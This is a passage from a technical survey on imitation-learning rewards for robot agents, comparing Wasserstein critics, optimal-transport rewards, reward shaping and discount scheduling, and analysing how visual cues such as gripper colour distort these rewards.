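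They also drew maps of the learned rewards for a simulated humanoid, whose states and actions together consist of 393 numbers. They projected the expert's data onto a plane and computed the reward at points across it. WAIL's reward rose smoothly towards the expert's data. GAIL's discriminator saturated when there were few demonstrations, and with 25 demonstrations it gave almost the same reward everywhere. The maps look like the one-dimensional example, but they show the rewards after training, and many of the points correspond to states and actions that neither expert nor agent would produce, so a flat map doesn't prove that the reward was flat where the agent was learning.

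Xiao and colleagues also argue that the critic, unlike GAIL's discriminator, remains a valid reward after training. The theory only partly supports this, because if the agent matches the expert exactly, every function has a gap of zero and a constant critic is as good as any other.

### Critics without the expert's actions

WAIL needs the expert's actions, but a critic can compare states instead. Gangwani and Peng use such a critic to choose which of the agent's own attempts to learn from. Their critic trains on the expert's states and scores each new attempt by its average f. A buffer keeps the five best attempts, and the agent can imitate these with AIRL because its own actions are recorded. On simulated walking and running tasks with measured states, the method did better than a state-only GAIL on three robots out of four when the expert and agent had the same physics. It did much better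 when the physics differed, for example when the agent had to walk under half the gravity. The agent's reward still came from a discriminator, but that discriminator compared the agent with its own earlier attempts, so both sets of data came from the same body in the same world.

*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test with its method, *WASABI*. A person carried a small four-legged robot through a leap, a wave-like gait, a rise onto its hind legs and a backflip. The recordings contained only ten numbers per time step, describing the velocity, orientation and height of the robot's body, with no images, joint angles or commands. The robot could not necessarily reproduce the motions under its own power.

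Li and colleagues trained one agent with a critic and another with a least-squares discriminator, whose loss pushes its output towards +1 for the expert and −1 for the agent. The least-squares loss was a remedy for saturation, but its usual reward is 0 for any output at or below −1. That reward therefore can't distinguish between agents that are far from the expert. The table gives the distance between the robot's body motion and the demonstration after training, with the two aligned to allow for differences in timing. Lower is better.

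| Motion | Critic | Least-squares discriminator | Robot standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 132 | 155 | 216 |
| Wave | 247 | 231 | 460 |
| Rise onto hind legs | 351 | 678 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 | 814 | 878 |

On the two easier motions, the losses did about equally well. On the harder ones, which are far from anything an untrained robot does, only the critic worked, and the backflip learned with it also succeeded on the real robot. This is what one would expect if the choice of distance matters most when the agent's behavior doesn't overlap with the expert's.

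Other differences between the two agents may have contributed. The researchers tuned each method separately, and for the backflip the critic received 16 consecutive observations and the discriminator only two. They also rescaled the critic's output to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before using it as a reward, which would magnify even small differences. And their gradient penalty pulls the slope towards 0 at the demonstrated observations instead of towards 1 between the two sets, so the critic is only loosely an estimate of a Wasserstein distance. (Because a rescaled reward is often negative early on, they also had to add a large penalty for crashing, to keep the robot from ending its attempts.)

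In a smaller experiment that bears more closely on superficial cues, the researchers used demonstrations from a simulated expert and gave the discriminator or critic either the body's motion alone or the robot's full configuration. The extra measurements make it easier to tell expert from agent. When they were included, the least-squares agent's score for rising onto the hind legs fell from 1.07 to 0.44, while the score of the critic's agent rose from 1.54 to 1.68. Both agents got worse at the backflip, where the least-squares agent fell from 0.12 to 0.06 and the critic's agent from 0.36 to 0.28. An agent trained on a handcrafted reward scored 2.24 and 0.77 on the two tasks. Additional inputs therefore seem to interfere less with the critic, at least on one task.

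The researchers also used the small robot's recordings to train ANYmal, a much larger robot. The difference in body height would have been present in every observation, like the colour of the gripper. They removed it by hand, adding 0.25 metres to the recorded heights, so the transfer's success doesn't show that a critic can work despite such an offset.

### When critics fail

A critic's output is unbounded, which can make the reward flat again. In *HumanMimic*, Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to walk and run like the people in motion-capture recordings. Their critic received 78 hand-picked measurements per time step, and the reward was e^f, where f is the critic's output. Early in training, when the robot moved nothing like a person, f quickly fell to large negative values, so the reward was almost zero and the robot failed to learn natural motion. Raising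 f from −8 to −7, for example, increases the reward by only 0.0006. GAIfO's reward flattens in the same way. Tang and colleagues solved the problem by passing the critic's output through an S-shaped function in the loss, which keeps the scores moderate but loses the constant force that made a critic attractive.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*, report less benefit from Wasserstein critics. In simulated control tasks where the demonstrations contained both states and actions, the Wasserstein loss and gradient penalties had only negligible effects on training stability. The tests were preliminary, and the paper had the unusual aim of using a few demonstrations to train a collection of policies that walk in different ways. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the Wasserstein loss as a reliable fix. Their own method still uses Wasserstein training,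 but on compressed features.

### Rewards from a transport plan

The first definition of the distance can be used without a critic. If the agent's attempt and the expert's demonstration are both finite lists of observations, a program can compute a transport plan between them and penalize each of the agent's observations by its share of the transport cost. This avoids saturation because no network has to learn to separate expert from agent.

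Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, do this during the attempt. Finding the plan with the smallest average distance requires the whole attempt, so their method, PWIL, builds a plan greedily. It matches each new observation to the nearest demonstrated observation that still has room, and one that is full can't be used again in that attempt. The greedy plan's average distance can't be lower than the true distance, but it can be higher. Suppose the expert's two frames show the block at 0 and 10 cm, and the agent's show it first at 4 cm and then, after it slips, at 0. The greedy plan matches 4 with 0 and then 0 with 10, for an average distance of 7 cm. The best plan matches 4 with 10 and 0 with 0, for an average of 3 cm.

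The reward at step t is

r_t = 5 · exp(−5 · T · c_t / √n)

where T is the length of the attempt, c_t is the cost charged to the step and n is the number of state and action measurements. Since each step carries 1/T of the total weight, T · c_t is simply the average distance to the matched observations.

Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL on six simulated locomotion and reaching tasks, again with vectors of states and actions. They measured distance in units of the expert's standard deviation along each dimension. They mainly compared PWIL with the discriminator-based method of Kostrikov and colleagues. PWIL finished ahead on four tasks, level on one and behind on the reaching task, although the discriminator-based method learned faster on three of the six. On the humanoid, PWIL learned to run from a single demonstration with 19 of every 20 steps removed, while the discriminator-based method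 did poorly even after an extensive search for good settings.

These results depended on details of the method. Without the rescaling by standard deviations, performance dropped clearly on every task but one. Performance also fell on three tasks when each demonstrated observation could be matched any number of times, which allowed the agent to stay near a few of them. The agent also started with the expert's states and actions in its replay memory. A version given only the expert's states still learned something on all tasks.

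The exponential in PWIL's reward also makes it less useful to an agent that starts far from the expert. If every measurement is one standard deviation off, the reward is 0.034 out of a possible 5. At two standard deviations it is 0.0002, so an agent even farther off gains almost nothing from a small improvement.

### Imitation from observation with a fixed distance

Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, keep the reward linear in the cost and do without the expert's actions. After each attempt, their program computes a transport plan P between the agent's transitions and the expert's. The reward for the agent's transition at time t is

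r_t = −Σ_j P(t, j) · d((s_t, s_{t+1}), (s_j, s_{j+1})_E)

where j runs over the expert's transitions. Added up over an attempt, these rewards equal minus the Wasserstein distance, so an agent that maximises its total reward minimises the distance. The program finds the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which spreads the matches out slightly in exchange for speed. For d, the researchers use the square root of the Euclidean distance, which makes very large differences count for less.

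The reward for one observation depends on the whole attempt. When each observation in the slipping-block example is a single frame, the optimal plan gives the frame at 4 cm a reward of −3 and the frame at 0 cm a reward of 0, because the expert also has a frame at 0 cm. Lifting the block from 4 to 5 cm would still raise the total reward from −3 to −2.5.

The experiments used state vectors on five simulated locomotion tasks. The table shows the final scores, as a fraction of the expert's, after one demonstration without actions. OPOLO combines adversarial training with a network that infers actions.

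| Task | Chang and colleagues | OPOLO | PWIL, states only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Running robot | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Four-legged walker | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

These are strong results for a method with no learned reward. The advantage over OPOLO was less consistent on three further robot tasks. With one demonstration, the transport reward performed clearly better on one task, and OPOLO performed slightly better on the other two.

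Chang and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using ten demonstrations. Replacing their plan with PWIL's greedy one lowered the scores by 1% to 45%. Comparing single states instead of transitions made almost no difference on four tasks but lowered the score by 34% on the two-legged walker. Replacing the square root of the Euclidean distance with the distance itself had little effect on the score except on the humanoid, where it fell by 23%.

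Replacing the fixed distance with a learned one did by far the most damage. The learned distance came from Sinkhorn imitation learning, an earlier transport method that compares features from a network trained to push expert and agent as far apart as possible. With this distance, the scores fell by between 18% and 102%. The method still used a transport plan, so transport alone can't explain why the original version worked so well. Like a discriminator, the feature network is trained to enlarge whatever difference separates the two sets of recordings. A fixed distance avoids this, which may matter as much as the change from a divergence to a Wasserstein distance.

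### A humanoid that starts out of reach

The most recent comparison varies how far the agent starts from the expert. In *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk like a person in a motion-capture clip. In one condition, each attempt began in a posture from the clip. In the other, the robot began standing still in its default pose, so that its early observations would be far from the demonstration. The reward used ten consecutive frames of 239 motion measurements each, and no images.

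Their method, FMP, combines a transport plan with a learned reward. After every round of practice, a program computes the plan by matching samples of the robot's recent motion with samples of the demonstrated motion. A network then learns to score motion in agreement with the plan. It trains on both motions the robot has performed and artificial ones that lie on the straight lines from these to their matches in the demonstration. The artificial motions are meant to make the reward accurate where the robot will have to go next, which corresponds to the unvisited stretch between d and 0 in the one-dimensional example. They compared FMP with *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), a widely used method with a discriminator.

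| Reward | Speed from demonstrated postures (m/s) | Speed from the default pose (m/s) | Falls from the default pose, in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMP | 0.727 | 0.338 | 129 |
| FMP without the artificial motions | 0.571 | 0.147 | 243 |
| Transport score used directly | 0.518 | −0.021 | 196 |
| Average of the matched motions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| AMP (discriminator) | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0 |

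AMP learned to walk when it started in postures from the demonstrations. When it started from the default pose, it learned only to stand, and its leg joints moved through less than 3% of the expert's range. The distance argument predicts this stall, and no superficial cue was involved. But starting in mid-stride also makes walking easier to discover under any reward, and FMP lost more than half its speed when it didn't start that way.

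The table also shows that a transport plan isn't sufficient. With the transport score as the direct reward, the robot moved its legs but made no progress from the default pose. A simpler reward, for staying close to the average of the matched expert motions, failed in both conditions. The plan matched each of the robot's motions with many phases of the walking cycle at once, and averaging a left step with a right step cancels most of the movement. According to Zou and colleagues, the average kept only 10% to 13% of the expert's leg speed. They used one clip and one training run per method, and they state that the results don't show that saturation alone explains AMP's behaviour. They also didn't compare FMP with WAIL or PWIL.

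### The choice of ground distance

Whether a smaller distance also means being closer to success depends on the ground distance, which Zhu and colleagues call a modelling choice. They show that a different ground distance changes the best plan even if the recordings stay the same. They name a poor ground distance and weak alignment in time as the two main ways in which transport rewards mislead an agent. Their survey explains how the methods work without ranking their performance, so it supports the argument about overlap more than any claim that distances outperform discriminators in practice.

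A reasonable distance is easy to find for joint angles and velocities, as the results with ordinary Euclidean distances show. For a robot that has to move around obstacles, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another may be a better distance, and a transport plan can use it directly. Images are harder because their pixel values can differ greatly even when the task-relevant difference is small. Zhu and colleagues report that methods for images therefore usually measure distance between learned features.

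PWIL's last experiment is the only one described here that computed a transport reward from images. A simulated hand had to open a door whose position changed between attempts, and the reward came from 25 human demonstrations without actions. Dadashi and colleagues first trained a network to align the demonstrations in time, so that frames from the same stage of door opening received similar features. They then used the Euclidean distance between these features as the ground distance, and the agent learned to open the door consistently.

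The training taught the network to represent progress at the task, which is what a ground distance for images should measure. But the demonstrations and the agent's attempts all came from the same simulated scene, and the researchers presented the experiment as a proof of concept and did not compare it with a discriminator. None of these experiments included a difference like the one in the block task, where the expert's light gripper would add to the distance from every frame that the arm could produce.

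## The view that the agent needs further guidance

An agent can stall even when its imitation reward is sound, because it may settle on an easy behaviour that earns part of the reward before it discovers the harder one that earns all of it. On this view, even with a better discriminator or distance measure, the agent needs a signal that marks progress at the task.

*Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2023) uses a six-state model of block stacking to illustrate the problem. The arm should reach for the first block, grasp it, lift it and carry it over the second block, all within five steps. A perfect discriminator gives +1 for each state-action pair in the expert's demonstration and −1 for any other, so the demonstrated route earns 5. The arm can also move its empty gripper straight to the second block, which earns −1, and hover there for the remaining four steps as the expert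 did at the end, for a total of 3. In the paper's run, the agent happened to try this shortcut first. Its next two attempts began correctly, but both times it dropped the block and finished with −1. By then, having never completed the demonstrated route, it estimated the future reward at 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for reaching towards the first block.

On a simulated robot arm, the discriminator-based method of Kostrikov and colleagues failed in the same way. The arm learned to hover near the second block, and even behavioural cloning did better. The discriminator received states and actions rather than images, so a visual cue can't explain the failure. Ablett and colleagues solved the problem by recording further demonstrations of simpler tasks, such as reaching and lifting. The arm also practises these tasks, each with its own discriminator, and the policy for the main task learns from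 all the experience. With the same total amount of demonstration data, the new method matched the expert on three of four tasks. But someone had to choose the simpler tasks and record the expert's actions in each.

### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* guides the agent more directly by adding a reward for progress, but a carelessly chosen reward can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

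Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The engineer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as the height of the block. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Raising the block earns a reward, and lowering it again costs as much once discounting is taken into account. Their theorem states that adding F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The converse also holds, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains in a review of the theory. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other change based on single transitions can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

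The proof consists of adding up F along an attempt that visits the states s_0, s_1, …, s_N:

Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, as γ^t Φ(s_t) at the end of one step and as −γ^t Φ(s_t) at the start of the next, so these terms cancel. Φ(s_0) is the same for every policy because the agent hasn't acted yet.

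The term γ^N Φ(s_N) does depend on what the agent does. If attempts never end, it shrinks to zero, provided that Φ is bounded. If they do end, the engineer has to set the potential of the last state to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what happens otherwise. An agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. When attempts stop after a fixed number of steps, the state in which an attempt stops must also have a potential of zero, but the same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another attempt.

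The theorem holds no matter how bad the potential is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to get the potential from a model that processes images and text. The model's mistakes can't change which policies are optimal, but they can affect how fast the agent learns. According to Klassen's slides, a good potential Φ approximates the total reward that the best policy would still earn from each state. If the approximation were exact, the best action would have an expected shaped reward of 0 and any worse action a negative one, so the agent could choose well without looking ahead.

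### Why shaping cannot rescue a constant reward

Suppose the gripper's colour has saturated the discriminator, so every frame the arm produces earns the same reward c. If all attempts last N steps, the total discounted reward is c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) whatever the arm does, so every policy is optimal, including one that never moves. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so every policy is still optimal after shaping.

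For example, let Φ be the block's height in centimetres, γ = 0.99 and N = 200. The arm raises the block by 20 cm in its fiftieth step and holds it there until the end. The lift gives a discounted reward of 12.1. Each step of holding then gives −0.2 before discounting, because 0.99 · 20 − 20 = −0.2, and these rewards add up to −9.4 after discounting. In the last step the potential drops to zero, which gives a discounted reward of −2.7. The total is zero, the same as for an arm that leaves the block on the table.

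The arm may still lift the block for a while early in training. Bahrpeyma describes a proof by Wiewiora from 2003 for Q-learning with a table, an algorithm that stores an estimate of future reward for every state and action. Shaping such a learner has the same effect on its updates as starting its estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero. The height potential is therefore like an initial guess that a raised block is valuable. If the imitation reward is constant, nothing in the arm's experience supports this guess, and further training wears it away. (The equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.)

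An engineer who forgot to set the last potential to zero might get a better result, but only because the mistake would change the objective. The total shaping reward would then be γ^200, or 0.13, times the block's final height, so the arm could learn to finish with the block in the air.

If the discriminator's reward still contains some information, shaping can help the arm find good states sooner, but it can't make a faint reward stronger. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change. In the earlier odds example, the visual cue reduced the gap in reward between a good and a bad state to 0.0037. Once the initial guidance has worn off, the arm's choice between actions again depends on gaps of that size, which errors in its estimates can still obscure.

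An added term can therefore help an agent with a constant reward only if it changes which policies are optimal. A bonus for every step with the block more than 10 cm above the table would do this, and the arm could learn to hold the block up. But since the other reward is constant, the bonus would be the arm's whole objective, including any errors in it. For instance, if a program estimated the height from the block's apparent size in a camera above the table, the arm could also earn the bonus by making the program overestimate the height. A bonus given at every step also brings back the problem of attempts that can end early. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, warns that such a bonus can favour longer attempts.

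Demonstrations that include actions can supply a trustworthy reward term. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) shows, under its assumptions about the expert, that the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking an action equals the true reward plus a potential-based term. This log-probability therefore contains the information about the task that a potential alone lacks, but estimating it requires the expert's actions, which a video doesn't record.

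### Adding a reward for the task itself

The most common addition is a reward for the task:

r = w_task · r_task + w_imitation · r_imitation

*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) combines two rewards, balanced by the weights w. A user specifies the task reward, and a discriminator trained on motion clips supplies a reward for moving in the right style. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to a simulated four-legged robot, using 1.95 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd walking and trotting. They gave imitation a weight of 0.6 and the task a weight of 0.4. The task reward was for moving forward at a commanded speed, with penalties for faults such as drifting sideways. On flat ground, the robot's joints followed the dog's closely.

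A walking speed is easy to specify and measure. For the block task, the equivalent would be a sensor for the block's height or a program that recognises success, but imitation was meant to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) doesn't need the expert's actions because its discriminator compares pairs of states. But it adds the environment's reward for achieving the goal, so something still has to recognise the goal.

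If a visual cue makes the imitation reward constant, the arm learns from the task reward alone. It may still succeed, but the demonstrations no longer contribute. If the task reward is given only for a lifted block, the arm must again discover by chance how to lift it. A walking robot might reach the commanded speed with a gait nothing like a dog's. When the two rewards are combined, success at the task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator is working, and Lessa and colleagues sensibly report the rewards separately.

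The task reward also has to outweigh any false incentive the cue creates. In the odds example, an arm with a logit reward could gain by hiding its dark gripper behind the block. A bad state with the gripper hidden had a logit of about −1.4, compared with −5.5 for a good state in full view. If the task and imitation rewards had equal weights, the task reward would have to be more than 4.1 higher per step in the good state than in the bad one for the arm to do better in full view.

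### Distance to the goal and learned progress

The last frame of a demonstration usually shows the finished task, so an engineer could reward the agent for getting closer to that image. This requires no knowledge of the task beyond the demonstration, but it needs a sensible measure of distance between images. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, measured distance between features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the reward did poorly on all six simulated manipulation tasks they tried. They point out that such a reward ignores every frame of the demonstration except the last.

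A network can instead learn from the whole demonstration how far the task has advanced. In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, Lee, Szot and colleagues train a network on the expert's recordings and the agent's own experience to estimate how close a state is to the goal. *PROGRESSOR* (2025) learns to predict progress from unlabelled videos. Its predictions may be wrong for unfamiliar observations, so it trains the network to predict less progress for them while the agent practises.

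That precaution could be a problem for an arm with a dark gripper, because all of its frames would be unfamiliar to a network trained on videos of a light one. If the network learned to lower its predictions for all of them, its reward would be as flat as a saturated discriminator's. Neither source tests this case. An engineer could also use a progress estimate as the potential Φ. The estimate's errors would then be harmless, but it couldn't make up for a constant reward.

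### Learning the early steps first

Liu and colleagues traced another kind of stall to the order in which a task's steps have to happen. In a simulated basketball task, an arm must grasp a ball and drop it into a basket. When they used only the early part of the demonstration, the arm quickly learned to grasp the ball. When they used all of it, the arm swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

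The reward, which came from a transport plan, explains why. The empty gripper followed the expert's path for most of the attempt, so most of its frames resembled the demonstration. In some attempts the arm lifted the ball and earned more at first, but then it dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket, and lost more than it had gained. So the agent learned to avoid lifting the ball. Liu and colleagues say a task has *progress dependency* when the agent has to master an earlier behaviour before it can move on to a later one.

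*Automatic discount scheduling*, the proposed remedy, changes the discount factor γ but not the reward. The reward at step i has weight γ^(i−1), so a low γ makes the agent concentrate on the start of the attempt. The schedule raises γ as the agent masters more of the demonstration.

To measure mastery, a program finds the most similar expert frame for each of the agent's frames and checks how well the matches keep their order. If five successive frames match the expert's frames 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4, the longest increasing subsequence is 1, 2, 3, 4, so the score is 4. The program keeps a count k of the steps that the agent can follow. It raises k by one when the agent's first k + 1 frames score at least 90% as high against some demonstration as the two least similar demonstrations score against each other. The discount factor is then

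γ = 0.2^(1/k)

which gives rewards after step k a weight of at most 0.2. For k = 10, γ is 0.85, and for k = 100 it is 0.98.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each agent had ten image-only demonstrations, and the results are averages over eight runs. The new method had a higher final success rate than GAIfO, BCO and the same transport reward with γ fixed at 0.99 on seven tasks, and it learned faster than all three on eight. It also beat fixed discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, and generally did better than schedules that raised γ at a preset pace. The constant 0.2 worked across the tasks but was not always best. Smaller values helped with basketball, where the difficult step comes early, and larger ones helped with an assembly task, where it comes late.

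Adding the schedule to GAIfO significantly improved it on five of the nine tasks. The discriminator's reward on those tasks must already have contained usable information about the early steps, because a constant reward would give every policy the same total at any discount factor. The demonstrations came from scripted policies in the same simulator, and the paper describes no difference in appearance between expert and agent. The improvement therefore shows that the schedule can fix a stall caused by the order of the steps, but not that it can fix one caused by a visual cue.

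### Rewarding the demonstration in order

Automatic discount scheduling compares the first k + 1 frames of an attempt with the first k + 1 of a demonstration, which makes sense if the two proceed at a similar pace. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, consider a harder case, where the agent has only one video, in which the expert pauses or speeds up.

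Their small examples show how existing rewards fail. An ordinary transport plan ignores order, so an agent that goes through the stages of a task backwards can earn as much as one that does them correctly. Dynamic time warping matches frames in order but lets many of them share a match, so the agent can wait at an intermediate stage until the last few frames. TemporalOT restricts the transport plan to frames at about the same point in both recordings, and can give a higher reward to a slow agent that never finishes than to a fast one that does.

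Huey and colleagues' reward, ORCA, measures how well the agent has covered all the frames of the video in order. The score for how well the agent's frame t matches the video's frame j is m_j(t) = exp(−λ · d), where d is the distance between the two frames' features and λ is a constant. The coverage of the first j video frames by time t is

K_j(t) = the larger of K_j(t − 1) and K_{j−1}(t) · m_j(t)

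The first term preserves what the agent has already achieved. The second multiplies the coverage of the earlier frames by the current match, so a poor early match limits all later coverage. If an arm gets only close enough to a stick to reach a match of 0.3, then performs the rest perfectly without it, its coverage can't exceed 0.3. The reward at time t is K_{T−1}(t) · m_T(t), where T is the video's last frame, so the agent must stay in the final position to keep earning it.

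ORCA was tested on ten Meta-World tasks. The video kept its original speed for the first fifth and then ran five to ten times faster. The score was the number of successful time steps as a fraction of the expert's. ORCA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for ordinary transport and 0.01 for dynamic time warping. A simple rule that marked each video frame as completed once the agent came close enough scored 0.16. ORCA's scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 1.25 on pushing a bottle with a stick, which means it succeeded sooner than the expert, but 0.01 on basketball and 0.00 on pushing a small object to a target.

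The agents in these tests used TemporalOT for the first half of training because ORCA can also reward a shortcut. An agent trained with ORCA from the start pushed the bottle without picking up the stick. The arm began close enough to the stick to partially match the early frames, and the later frames then earned it a high score. Starting with TemporalOT raised the average from 0.33 to 0.57 with normal-speed videos but made almost no difference with the fast videos (0.50 against 0.49).

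In a second experiment, a simulated humanoid had to move its arms into four poses while standing. ORCA averaged 43.3 successful steps and TemporalOT 6.55. ORCA did better without the TemporalOT phase, averaging 62.9, because TemporalOT had almost entirely failed. This experiment used more information than a single video contains. Ready-made image features gave rewards too noisy for any of the methods, so the researchers trained a network on 9,038 images with known joint positions. They also added a hand-written reward for staying upright. In both experiments, the policies received exact measurements of the simulated robot, and only the reward used images.

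The expert and agent looked alike in these experiments too, so ORCA's results, like those of automatic discount scheduling, concern timing rather than appearance. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that a policy will fail if the video contains stages the agent can never reach. If the expert's gripper is light and the agent's is dark, every frame could be partly unreachable. If the difference in colour lowered the score for a perfect match in each frame from 1 to 0.9, an agent that covered a 100-frame video flawlessly would receive a reward of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. An equal reduction in every frame would preserve the ranking of attempts but leave the arm with a very small reward.

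## Whether a Wasserstein reward ignores a visual cue

A Wasserstein reward can guide an agent whose observations don't overlap with the expert's, but in the experiments described so far, the agent and expert differed mainly in how they moved. If their grippers have different colours, part of the distance between the recordings remains no matter how the arm moves. The agent has to learn from the part it can change, and the ground distance determines how much that part affects the reward.

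### Position and brightness

Suppose each observation consists of two numbers, the arm's position and the brightness of its gripper. The expert's only observation has position 0 and brightness 0, and the agent's has position 1 and brightness 10. The expert's gripper is darker here to keep the numbers simple. The agent can change its position but not its brightness, so the best it can do is reach position 0 with brightness 10. If the brightnesses matched, this move would reduce the distance from 1 to 0 under all four ground distances below.

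| Ground distance | Before the move | After the move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 10.05 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Square root of Euclidean distance | 3.170 | 3.162 | 0.008 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 before and after the move, so all four distances improve on it. But with the Euclidean distance, the most common choice, the cue reduces the gain to a twentieth. The first two distances add separate terms for the differences in position and brightness, so brightness contributes a constant and position keeps its full effect. The Euclidean distance is the square root of such a sum, which changes little with position once brightness has made the sum large. With the square root of the Euclidean distance, which Chang and colleagues used in tests without a visual cue, the cue reduces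 the gain to less than a hundredth.

A gain of 0.05 may still be enough to learn from, but small changes in brightness can outweigh it. If the arm leans into a shadow and its gripper's brightness falls from 10 to 9.9, the Euclidean distance falls by 0.10, twice the gain from moving all the way to the right position. With absolute differences, the distance would fall by 0.1 for the shadow and by 1 for the move.

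A visual cue's effect on a Wasserstein reward depends on its size relative to the task error. If the agent were 10 units from the right position and only 1 unit too bright, reaching that position would reduce the Euclidean distance from 10.05 to 1, a gain of 9.05, compared with 10 if the brightness already matched. The engineer's choice of units for position and brightness therefore affects the reward.

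Dividing each feature by the expert's standard deviation, as Dadashi and colleagues did, can strengthen the cue's effect. The expert's gripper has nearly the same brightness in every frame, so the standard deviation of its brightness is small. If that standard deviation is 0.1 and the position's is 1, the brightness gap grows from 10 to 100 units, and the Euclidean gain shrinks to 0.005.

Distances between raw images can also fail to reward partial progress. Suppose a greyscale picture with a plain background shows a block of 6 by 6 pixels and a gripper that covers 200 pixels. The gripper is in the right place but has the wrong shade, the block is in the wrong place, and every mismatched pixel is off by 0.5. The block accounts for 72 of these pixels, 36 where it is and 36 where it should be. Moving it to the right place lowers the Euclidean distance from 8.25 to 7.07, a gain of 1.18, compared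 with 4.24 if the grippers matched. But the distance before the move is the same whether the block is 7 pixels from its target or 40. Absolute differences between pixels can preserve the full gain for a finished move despite the gripper's shade, but they also give no reward for getting closer.

### What a critic learns from the same example

A critic may change its score by at most 1 for each unit of Euclidean distance, so the squares of its slopes in position and brightness can add up to at most 1. To separate the agent at (1, 10) from the expert at (0, 0) as much as possible, the score must rise at the full rate along the straight line from agent to expert. The slope is then 0.995 in brightness and only 0.0995 in position. A small step towards the right position therefore earns the arm about a tenth of what it would earn without the cue.

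The slope in position shrinks further as the arm improves. An ideal critic retrained with the arm at position 0.5 has a slope of 0.05, and one retrained with the arm at 0.1 has a slope of 0.01. Without the cue, the slope would stay at 1 all the way to the target. The critic behaves like the Euclidean transport cost because both depend on the same distance.

A trained critic may do worse. If it ignores position and scores only how dark the gripper is, it separates expert and agent by 10, which is 99.5% of the maximum of 10.05. Using position would add at most 0.05, so training does very little to make the critic use it. A critic's corrections don't fade as a discriminator's do, but the slope limit forces a trade-off between position and brightness.

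An engineer could remove this competition by limiting the slope in each input separately, which corresponds to summed absolute differences. The critic could then use a slope of 1 in both position and brightness. The usual gradient penalty limits the combined slope instead. Limiting the slope doesn't by itself protect against distractions. In the lifting tests by Żołna and colleagues, a discriminator with spectral normalisation still failed when the scene contained two extra blocks.

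### A cue that changes the transport plan

So far the cue has been constant. A cue that varies within a recording can also change which frames the transport plan matches. Suppose a lamp beside the table is on in only some frames, and write each frame as (position, brightness). The expert's two frames show the arm at position 0 in dim light and position 1 in bright light, or (0, 0) and (1, 10). The agent's frames show it at position 1 in dim light and position 0 in bright light, or (1, 0) and (0, 10).

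If the lamp is irrelevant, the agent has made no mistake, since both recordings contain positions 0 and 1 once each. But matching frames by position pairs a dim frame with a bright one, which gives an error of 10 per pair. Matching them by brightness gives an error of only 1 per pair, so the plan does that, and the average error is 1. The agent can reduce this error only by moving to position 0 when the light is dim and to position 1 when it is bright, so the reward teaches it to follow the lamp.

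Switching to summed absolute differences doesn't help here, because the four costs are the same as with the Euclidean distance. The units do matter. If the dim and bright frames differed by 0.5 instead of 10, the optimal plan would match equal positions, and the error would be 0.5. The error would be zero only if the ground distance left out brightness, but that would be wrong if the task were to move when the lamp comes on. The Wasserstein distance still provides a signal when the recordings don't overlap, but the differences reflected in that signal depend on the ground distance.

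One variant avoids comparing an agent's frame directly with an expert's. The *Gromov–Wasserstein* distance, which Zhu and colleagues recommend when the two sides have different bodies or sensors, compares the distances within each recording:

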